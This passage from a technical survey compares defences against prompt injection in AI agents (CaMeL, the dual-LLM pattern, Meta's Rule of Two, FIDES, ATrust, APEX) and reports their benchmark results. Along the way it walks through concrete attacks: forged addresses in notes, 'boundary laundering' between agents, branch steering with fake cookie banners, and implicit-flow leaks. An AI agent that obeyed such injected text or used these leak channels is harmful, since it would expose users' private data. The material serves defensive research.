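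The same page claims that six layers of defence "prevent agents from leaking private data", and uses Willison's trifecta to explain how. Its diagram defines private data as secrets and credentials. The design protects those well, but the README in GitLost was neither a secret nor a credential. Protecting ordinary private files requires the restrictions on reading and publishing that GitHub added later, which work only where a maintainer has left them on.

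Even with every restriction in place, a hijacked agent can do harm within its permissions. An agent that can only read public code and post comments cannot leak a private file, but it could still tell a user, in the project's name, that a dangerous bug is harmless. An agent that can open pull requests could propose a change with a subtle weakness, which a reviewer would have to catch.

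## CaMeL: one model plans, another reads untrusted text, and code enforces the rules

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, records where each piece of text came from and who may read it. A system with such a record could have stopped the GitLost leak by refusing to post the comment. Before any model reads untrusted text, CaMeL also settles which actions the agent may take, so the text cannot add new ones.

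### Two models and a controller

The design grew out of a blog post, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which assumed that a model exposed to untrusted content could come under an attacker's control at any moment. The post proposed splitting the assistant in two. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them and stores the results in named variables.

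Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as variable 1. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize variable 1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the output as variable 2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then issues a command to show the user variable 2. Any hidden instruction in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools to carry it out.

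Willison allowed the quarantined model to answer the privileged model directly in only one case, when the answer has to come from a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is on the list, and a category name can't carry an instruction.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build and tiresome to use, and one mistake that let untrusted text through to the privileged model would defeat its protection. Two years later, Willison learned of another flaw from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), the paper that introduced CaMeL.

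Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and explains that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. The privileged model can plan this without reading the notes, but it has to send the document to whatever address the quarantined model finds in them. Someone who can edit the notes can therefore replace Bob's address with his own and receive the document.

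The two-model design therefore protects the control flow (which actions the assistant takes and in what order) but not the data flow (the values that go into those actions).

### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", keeps the two models and adds an interpreter that keeps track of values. The privileged model, or planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It then writes a complete program for the task. For Bob's document, a simplified version might be:

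```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = extract("Bob's address", notes, type=Email)
filename = extract("document Bob asked for", notes, type=Text)
document = fetch_file(filename)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The program is written in a restricted form of Python, which DeepMind chose because language models already write Python well. The interpreter runs it line by line and makes all the tool calls. At each "extract" line, it sends the notes to the quarantined model and specifies the type of answer it will accept. If the program requires an address, the model can return the wrong one but not a paragraph of text.

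The interpreter also attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds: sources, which record where the value came from, and readers, which record who may read it. A value that depends on other values inherits their tags. Bob's address therefore carries a tag for the notes file, and the document carries a tag for the people who have access to it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but the capabilities Hardy favoured are tickets that give their holder a right. CaMeL's tags record facts about a value, and a separate policy decides what to do about them.

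A policy is a Python function written in advance. Before a tool call, the interpreter gives the policy the tool's name, the arguments and their tags. The policy then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. In Willison's example, the assistant may always fetch an email but may send one only to a trusted recipient. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

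This arrangement also benefits privacy, because the company that hosts the planner receives the user's request but not her files or mail. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on her own machine.

### What someone can change by editing the notes

Suppose an attacker edits the notes before the user makes her request. He can't add a step to the program, because the planner writes it without reading the notes and the interpreter doesn't treat text from the notes as code. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. An instruction in the notes to search the mailbox for passwords does nothing if the program contains no search. If the program has branches, the notes may influence which one runs, but the planner wrote all of them.

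He can still change the address and the file name. If he substitutes his own address, a policy on sending email can compare it with the list of people who may read the document. He isn't on the list, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user.

He could instead leave Bob's address alone and change the file name to that of a salary list. The interpreter would fetch the salary list along with its own set of readers. If Bob isn't among them, the same policy stops the message. If he is, the assistant mistakenly sends him a confidential file that he didn't ask for but could have opened anyway.

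A policy that checked only where the address came from would have to accept or reject both the genuine address and the forged one, because they come from the same file and have the same source tag. Comparing the address with the document's readers avoids this problem, but it interrupts the user unless she has already shared the document with Bob, in which case he had less reason to ask her for it.

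### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, the benchmark that Muruaga also used. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) gives CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With CaMeL, GPT-4o completed 53.6 per cent of the tasks when there were no attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded when there were. In the paper's own run without a defence, GPT-4o completed 83.0 per cent of the tasks when there were no attacks, but 57.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. Under attack, the undefended model completed 50.0 per cent of the tasks, slightly below CaMeL's 54.5. On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended model.

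Later tests by other teams confirmed CaMeL's security but found it less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. This result may understate CaMeL's usefulness, since a competitor supplied the adapter.

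Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the effect of the policies separately from the rest of the design. They ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7 per cent of runs with the policies off and 37.5 per cent with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 70.8 and 37.5 per cent. The sample is small and the margins of error are wide, but the completion rate fell substantially with both models. Some of the tasks require the agent to read a file and make a payment based on it, which a policy that keeps untrusted values out of payments blocks.

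The same work shows how much protection the plan alone provides. Garby and colleagues examined all 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that no sensible program for the task would include, so it should fail even without policies. In the other 47, the program already contained the kind of action the attacker wanted, and only a check on the values could stop the attack. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in any run that finished.

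One task, which asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, was an exception to this division. With the policies off, the planner wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on what the file requested. An attacker who changed the file could then choose the agent's actions without changing the program. A fixed plan therefore protects the user only to the extent that it specifies which actions the agent will take.

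According to Garby and colleagues, two injections succeeded elsewhere in CaMeL's own evaluation. In one, a similar task, the user told the agent to pay whatever a document specified, and the attacker had changed the document. The CaMeL paper treats this as outside its threat model because the user had asked the agent to trust the file. In the other, the agent quoted some hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because it checks the output for particular strings.

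A score of zero on AgentDojo is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Bhagwatkar and colleagues got the same score with a much simpler defence, in which a second model removes suspicious instructions from whatever the tools return. With this defence, the agent completed 74.1 per cent of tasks, well above CaMeL's figure. But they concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, and adaptive attacks have repeatedly beaten filters of this kind. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no added defence in a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues built for teams of agents.

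The better argument for CaMeL is therefore that the planner doesn't receive an attacker's text, however it is worded. This holds even for attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided the interpreter has no bugs and the planner's only input is what the user wrote.

### Tasks that need a new plan

The drawback of this protection is that the planner has to anticipate every step of a task. This is easy for a request to pay a bill, which takes one step to read the bill and another to send the money. But suppose the user asks an agent to buy something, and the shop's checkout page requires a login and then a code sent by email. An ordinary agent can read the page and adjust, but CaMeL can continue only if the planner has already written those steps into the program.

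*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. It introduced 60 new tasks that all require this, involving shopping, GitHub and everyday errands. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. The attacks all failed too, but that is no achievement when the agent completes no tasks. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53.3 per cent.

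Li and colleagues chose these tasks because they need replanning, so CaMeL wouldn't necessarily fail at everything else people want from an agent. But the result does show that AgentDojo misses most of this loss of usefulness. They suggest that training may be a more practical defence, because Meta SecAlign completed 55.0 per cent of the tasks and let 9.0 per cent of attacks succeed. However, those were standard attacks, and the same model had done badly against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

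### Planning for a screen nobody has looked at yet

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents seem like the worst case for CaMeL because they normally take a new screenshot before deciding on each click. The paper's planner instead writes one long program with branches for the situations it expects, such as a cookie banner covering the page. At each branching point, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another quarantined model decides whether the description matches a condition in the program. The interpreter uses this yes-or-no answer to choose a branch.

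The programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of each program was fallbacks that never ran. Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a set of ordinary desktop tasks. In a single attempt, it completed 31 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. Given five attempts at each, it completed 62 at least once, which the paper reports as retaining "up to 57%" of performance. Five attempts is generous for an agent on a real computer, where a failed attempt may already have deleted a file or sent a message. The defence used 1.88 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent.

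This version has no policies on data. CaMeL can attach a rule to a tool for sending email because that tool always does the same thing. A click at a given point on the screen might log the user in, delete a file or open an advertisement, so there is no obvious rule to attach to it.

Foerster and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this gap through what they call branch steering. Many of the planner's programs include a step that looks for a cookie banner and closes it. An advertisement that looks like a cookie banner can get the agent to click it, which takes the agent to the attacker's site. The researchers tried to catch this by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and by having a second vision model check the first, but attacks got past both checks. A program long enough to handle any screen also gives an attacker more existing steps to exploit.

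### When one agent gives instructions to another

A company may run several agents, with one assigning work to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a team of three in which each agent had its own copy of CaMeL. The user asked them to summarise some job applications and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the applications, a coordinating agent had them summarised, and a notification agent received the summary with an instruction to send it.

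The attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents handled it as data, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a request from its user. The planner wrote a program that sent the summary to Slack and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and prove that, under mild assumptions, any such team with at least one untrusted data source is vulnerable to it. Willison raised much the same problem in 2023 about users who paste untrusted text into their requests, except that here a program does the pasting.

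Their remedy splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner gets only the names of the data variables. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and zero with two-part messages. These tests used a fixed set of attacks and no data policies.

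On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The two-part messages lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. Most failures came from committing to a program too early. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the program that had called it continued without detecting the substitution.

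Better models should therefore fail fewer tasks because of a fixed plan, since they can foresee more of what might happen. But if a policy forbids using an address from an untrusted file, even a better planner can't complete a task that requires it without breaking the rule. In Garby and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 each completed 18 of 48 runs with the policies on.

### Messages that are false but permitted

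An attacker can also do harm without breaking a policy. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks her assistant to email the day's schedule to her boss. A hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another step, but it can change the email's contents. The boss is a trusted recipient with permission to read the calendar, so a policy that checks only recipients and read permissions would allow the email.

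The same applies to anything the quarantined model writes for the user. The text might be a false summary of a contract or, as Willison warned in 2023, an instruction to copy something private into a website. CaMeL's tags could at least let an application show her that a summary came from a stranger's email, so she could be more careful with it.

CaMeL would stop the original attack on the mail assistant. The owner asks for replies to any messages about meetings, and the planner writes a program that goes through the new mail, checks her calendar and drafts an answer to each sender. The program never searches her old mail, so the stranger can't get anything from those messages. He could try to have her appointments copied into the reply, but he isn't allowed to read her calendar, so the policy would block the reply.

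The policy would also block an honest reply saying that she is free on Thursday, because that information comes from the calendar too. She would have to approve each reply, or somebody would have to write an exception that releases her free times but nothing else about her appointments. Security researchers call this kind of authorised release declassification. The exception would let any stranger find out when she is free, which is presumably acceptable to someone who wants an assistant to arrange meetings.

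### Leaks that the tags miss

A program can reveal a secret without sending it. If it contacts a website only when a bank balance is above a certain amount, the site's owner learns something about the balance from whether the request arrives. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's designers analysed leaks through conditional requests, through errors that change what happens next, and through timing. In CaMeL's strict mode, anything that happens inside a branch inherits the tags of the branch's condition. CaMeL's programs have no access to a clock.

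Garby and colleagues found a gap in this tracking, a kind of leak that computer scientists have known about for decades. The interpreter updates a variable's tags when the program assigns it a new value. Suppose a program starts with a public variable set to "true" and changes it to "false" only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and the variable keeps its public tag, even though its value depends on the balance. The policy will then allow a later step to send a message based on that variable.

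CaMeL can also leak data through the way it handles errors. When a program fails, CaMeL asks the planner to try again, in a loop that runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy refused a call may depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal one bit of that secret. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit this, but without a formal guarantee. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a related result for the two-model design with tags. An attacker who can see refused requests, including their arguments, can learn about private data from them, but an attacker who can see only which tool each request was for learns nothing.

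These leaks are much harder to exploit than the image addresses in EchoLeak. The attacker can't write the program, so he has to hope that an uncompromised planner happens to write one with the right flaw. But the interpreter is now part of the trusted computing base, and a mistake in it affects every program it runs. Garby and colleagues also noticed that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, which ordinary programs do all the time, removed the value's tag.

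They built a replacement, a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and used the proof-checking system Lean to verify that its interpreter enforces the labels. Their agent, Randori, first runs each program on made-up data, so that any errors it sends back to the planner contain nothing secret. The planner can also endorse specific untrusted values in advance, for example by declaring that it will accept the payment details in a certain file.

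With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 per cent of the banking runs, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make a payment according to a file that the attacker has replaced. Without endorsement, the system blocks this attack, but it also can't carry out the task when the file is genuine. Even a more careful interpreter couldn't resolve this, because the two cases differ only in whether the file is genuine.

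### Who writes the rules

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain security policies, and that frequent requests for approval wear them down. Willison is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about policies. He has worked in application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's permission system confusing. He also points out that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

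How serious this is depends on the application. A bank can write one rule about payments and apply it to all its customers, but a personal assistant needs rules about who may receive which document, and those differ from one user to the next. Sharing settings and contact lists can supply some of these rules, but much office work consists of sending people things they couldn't see before. A model could draft the policies from a plain-English description, though somebody would still have to check that the draft matches what the user meant.

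*CaMeLoT* addresses a narrower problem. CaMeL applies a policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an agent that investigates security alerts and may disconnect a computer from the network only with the response team's approval. If the program has no step for getting approval, CaMeL detects this only at the end of a long and expensive investigation.

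Their system checks the program before it starts. It maps every order in which the steps could run, then uses a standard verification tool to look for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can rewrite the program. The check also allows rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every ticket it opens. Because the check simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs. It also can't replace the checks during the run, because nobody knows in advance which address the quarantined model will find in the notes.

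### Simpler designs, and what Chrome borrowed

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include some of CaMeL's designers, describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action. CaMeL is an example of one, which they call "code-then-execute", and Willison's two-model design is another. The other four are simpler and more restrictive.

An "action selector" picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. This would suit a customer service bot that only has to direct people to the right page. A "plan-then-execute" agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, but an attacker can still influence what goes into those calls. In the "map-reduce" design, a separate model examines each document and returns a very limited answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious document can then make the answer about itself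 wrong, but it can't affect how the agent treats the others. "Context minimisation" removes the user's words from the prompt once the agent has acted on them, in case the user is the attacker.

For a product with a narrow purpose, one of these may provide most of CaMeL's protection without a special interpreter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and advise developers to build agents with more limited capabilities.

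Chrome's web-browsing agent includes a component called the User Alignment Critic, which Google says was "inspired partially" by the two-model pattern and CaMeL. The agent's main planning model still reads web pages, and Google accepts that this leaves it open to indirect injection. The critic is a separate model that decides whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. According to Google Cloud, it receives only metadata about the action and can veto it.

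Chrome's agent can therefore change its plan when a page turns out to require a login, which CaMeL cannot do unless its original plan allowed for one. In exchange, Google gives up the guarantee that a web page can't add a step. A hostile page can still cause the main model to propose a harmful action, and whether that action goes ahead depends on whether another model approves it.

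## Withdrawing privileges once untrusted text has been read: the Rule of Two and FIDES

CaMeL protects its planner by never showing it untrusted text, so the plan cannot adapt to what the text contains. Another approach is to let the model read whatever it needs, but withdraw privileges once it reads untrusted text. David C credits this idea to an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, who proposed that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop "to that of the party".

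That would leave the mail assistant with very few privileges. The stranger can send the owner another message, but he can't search her mailbox or write to her colleagues in her name. After opening his email, the assistant couldn't do those things either, even if she had asked it to. If it had read mail from several people, it would presumably keep only the privileges they all share. Nobody has to work out whether an email contains an attack, but the assistant loses the same privileges even when the email is honest.

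### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, is a coarse version that a developer can apply before writing any code. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in any session. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, with its actions approved by a person or "another reliable means of validation".

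The Rule of Two extends Willison's lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft, to harmful changes such as deleting files. The rule's name comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Willison (2025) notes in *Chromium Docs* that Chromium has told its programmers since 2019 to combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta's main example is an "Email-Bot" much like the mail assistant. Without A, it reads only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. Without B, it runs without sensitive data, such as in a test environment. Without C, it can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. None of these is quite the assistant the owner wanted. The first doesn't read mail from new customers, and the second has no real mailbox. The third is the most useful and resembles how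 Copilot drafts replies in Outlook.

An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. Hostile text from the web may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrusted input with the power to change state. An agent with that pair can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B may therefore write only to systems that aren't sensitive, for example in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

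Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule more defensible but harder to apply, because most things worth letting an agent change are sensitive to somebody. For example, a GitHub agent that can only read public code and post comments could still tell users that a dangerous bug is harmless. The agent has all three properties if the comment thread counts as a sensitive system. Otherwise, it complies with the rule and can still do that harm.

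### What human approval is worth

The rule relies on human approval for the agents people want most. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the best evidence so far on how well approval works. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands, and users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

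Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once per session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing these requests with a classifier, and the testers might have been more careful if the projects had been their own. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

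The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Willison points out that this still leaves 11 per cent. Human review would have stopped few of those, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. The classifier is also a model that an attacker can study. In tests with synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 12 per cent before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 per cent afterwards.

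Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent showed them, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Many of the plan rejections probably had nothing to do with security, but they suggest that people read the plans. Approval is therefore likely to work best when an agent rarely asks for it, so some other control has to handle the rest of its actions.

### Noninterference

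The Rule of Two restricts an agent according to what it could read. A more precise rule would depend on whether untrusted text actually affected a privileged action. The strictest such rule is called noninterference. Let t be the trusted input, such as the owner's request and the application's standing instructions, and let u be all the untrusted input. Let A(t, u) be the sequence of privileged actions that the agent takes. The agent satisfies noninterference if, for every t and every pair u and u′,

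A(t, u) = A(t, u′).

Models choose their words partly at random, so the comparison must use the same random choices in both runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) describes the equivalent property for secrets, where changing secret inputs must not change public outputs. Showing a violation of either property takes two runs, so a log of one run can't prove that an agent complies.

Neither an injection nor an honest email could change the actions of an agent that satisfied this definition. Suppose the owner asks her assistant to create a calendar event if a new message requests a meeting. Let u contain such a request and let u′ contain none. The assistant should create an event in the first case and do nothing in the second, but noninterference requires it to do the same in both. It must therefore get at least one case wrong, however good the model is.

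In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft generalise this example. They call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data contained, and data dependent otherwise. If the correct privileged actions depend on untrusted data, an agent that satisfies noninterference can't reliably complete the task. They classed 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10 per cent of its travel tasks, 43.8 per cent of its banking tasks and 42.9 per cent of its Slack tasks as data dependent.

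Even these figures understate the problem. In their analysis, a tool call can refer to an email without including its text, so forwarding an email counts as data independent. If the text of a message is part of the action, forwarding violates noninterference too.

A usable boundary therefore has to specify which influence it permits. *Secure-CUA* (2026), a design for agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses the term "bounded endorsement" for this. Untrusted content may affect the agent's actions, their targets and the data it enters, but only as a specification for the task allows.

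*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that decisions such as scoring a paper or ranking products should depend only on the task-relevant content of the untrusted text, whatever else an attacker adds. Users want this, but a program can check it only if somebody can define the relevant content. The condition also allows false content to affect the decision if it is relevant, such as a seller's false claim about battery life in a ranking of laptops.

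### Labels on every message

Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES, which attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines several pieces, the result is trusted only if every piece was trusted, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

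A model's output could depend on anything in its context, so the output gets the combined label of the whole context. Before a tool call, ordinary code can then check two policies:

- Consequential actions: the agent may take an action that matters only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- Confidentiality: the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The confidentiality policy alone does not prevent prompt injection. A stranger could still make the assistant send a private document to the wrong colleague if that colleague was allowed to read it. But the policy would have flagged the GitLost leak, in which an agent copied a private file into a public comment.

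Suppose the mail assistant uses these labels, and its operator has decided to trust mail from authenticated colleagues. The owner asks it to answer any messages about meetings. With each new item, the label on the assistant's context changes as follows:

| Item added to the context | Label on the item | Label on the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and the owner's request | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read |
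| A colleague's email proposing Tuesday | Trusted; owner and colleague | Trusted; owner and colleague |
| The owner's calendar | Trusted; owner only | Trusted; owner only |
| The stranger's email | Untrusted; owner and stranger | Untrusted; owner only |

After reading the colleague's email, the assistant may still reply to her. Once the assistant has read the calendar, the confidentiality policy blocks that reply because it might reveal an appointment. After the assistant reads the stranger's email, the policy on consequential actions stops it from sending anything to anybody, even if the stranger only asked about a conference. This is close to a literal implementation of Willison and Bista's principle.

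The label on a context can only become more restrictive, so a long session leaves the agent with a context that is untrusted and that hardly anyone may read. This problem is known as label creep. Starting a new session clears the label but also discards everything the agent has learned.

### Keeping the planner's context clean

FIDES postpones label creep by hiding data from the planner, the model that chooses the next tool call. Like CaMeL, it puts data in variables, but only when the data has a more restrictive label than the current context. It does this field by field, so the planner might receive an email's trusted timestamp with variable names in place of the subject and body.

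An operator can then require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted but allow the message text to be untrusted. If the owner asks for a summary of her mail to be sent to her manager, a separate model without tools writes the summary, and the planner sends it without reading it. The stranger can't redirect the message, although his email might make the summary empty or false.

CaMeL writes its whole program in advance, but the FIDES planner works one step at a time, so it can respond to what it finds. To create a calendar event only when someone has requested a meeting, it proceeds as follows:

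1. It fetches the emails, whose contents go into variables.
2. It has the separate model check whether any of them requests a meeting, and allows only the answers yes and no.
3. It reads the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it has the separate model extract the details into another variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

Strictly, the answer in step 3 makes the planner's context untrusted, so the policy should block the event. FIDES avoids this by including a value's type in its label. An operator can then write a policy that accepts an untrusted yes or no but rejects untrusted free text. This is a form of endorsement, an authorised exception that lets untrusted data influence a trusted action, and restricting the type limits that influence.

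A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 cases, so an operator who wants a firm limit on the total also has to restrict the number of questions. When the owner gave the instruction, she accepted that the stranger would control the answer about his own email and could put an event in her calendar by asking for a meeting.

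FIDES guarantees less than noninterference even for secrets. It restricts where data goes, but an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues decided that preventing this would be too restrictive, because the agent could hardly take any publicly visible action after reading something secret.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels and a trusted planner. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a later paper that builds on FIDES, also assumes a trusted planner. This assumption is reasonable as far as strangers are concerned, because the planner doesn't receive their text. The planner could still misread the owner's request or have a fault of its own.

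### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers rejected them after reading the results. One reason they gave for rejecting such cases was that the attack changed some text without changing the agent's actions, so the count of zero doesn't rule out attacks that make the agent write a false summary.

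The labels also made a score of zero easier to reach. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a real operator doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. One task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the descriptions of the transactions but treated the amounts as trusted. The planner changed the password because one amount was large, and no policy blocked the change. The sender of a payment chooses its amount, so with these labels a stranger might be able to trigger a password change by sending a large amount.

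The protection also reduced the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed. These are the percentages completed when there was no attack:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The second row shows the effect of label creep. Travel was unaffected because many of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks. Hiding data in variables recovered part of the loss in the other three categories. Across all four categories, FIDES's average completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with checks, but about 34 points lower than that of the ordinary agent without checks.

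GPT-4o often confused the variables or made unnecessary calls that tainted the context. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. But a better model can't fix every failure, because the policies, like CaMeL's, block payments that follow instructions in a file.

### Who endorses

Costa and colleagues describe another way to limit label creep, which is to find out which messages influenced a model's answer and generate it again from those alone. The new answer doesn't inherit labels from the messages left out. But this doesn't help when the answer needs the stranger's email. In that case, somebody or something has to endorse part of the email.

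In Garby and colleagues' labelled programming language, endorsement is the only operation that relaxes noninterference for integrity, so an auditor knows where to look for exceptions. But their agent writes its own programs, including the endorsements in them. Garby and colleagues sketch two restricted forms of endorsement but do not formally characterise what either achieves.

*PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, hides untrusted memories behind opaque references until they are endorsed. It proves that, under matching conditions, an attacker can influence the agent only through what the system displays. The attacker can still change a preview, influence the decision to endorse, or write something that an automatic verifier accepts.

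*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, November 2026) trains a small model to make the decision. The trusted context starts with only the user's request. Whenever a tool returns text, the small model splits it into segments and marks each one as related or unrelated to the task. It adds a condensed version of the related segments to the trusted context, then uses that context to judge the next text. This should keep out both advertisements and injected instructions, because the task needs neither.

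This approach suits tasks whose next step depends on a web page or an email. On AgentDyn, where CaMeL completed no tasks, ATrust reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 37.80 to 4.37 per cent. It also raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 55.52 to 61.13 per cent.

The protection comes largely from the small model's training. In tests with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 3.61 per cent of attacks succeeded. The rate rose to 23.74 per cent when Zhang and Lu replaced the trained model with GPT-4o-mini, and to 35.06 per cent when they used Qwen3-Coder, a far larger model. Attacks aimed at the trained model also succeeded more often. An automated search raised the rate from 3.61 to 8.26 per cent, and a single added sentence that vouched for the source raised it to 12.11 per cent. The stronger adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues would probably raise it further.

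Relevance is also a poor substitute for trustworthiness. If someone has altered the account number on a bill, that number is still relevant to paying the bill, so a model that checks only for relevance will probably let it through.

### A contract written in advance

*APEX* (October 2026) determines what to endorse before the agent reads anything untrusted. A model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where each value in them may come from. If a user asks the agent to pay the cheapest of three quotes, the contract might allow one payment, to the account on whichever quote has the lowest price. The price and the account number can come from strangers, but an emailed request for a second payment has no effect on the contract.

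APEX checks each action just before it happens. It traces the proposed values back through a record of the agent's tool calls and refuses the action if the contract can't account for them, so it doesn't need to track labels through the model's reasoning. APEX also replaces some untrusted values that the task doesn't need with unique decoys. If a decoy appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used information that the contract didn't endorse.

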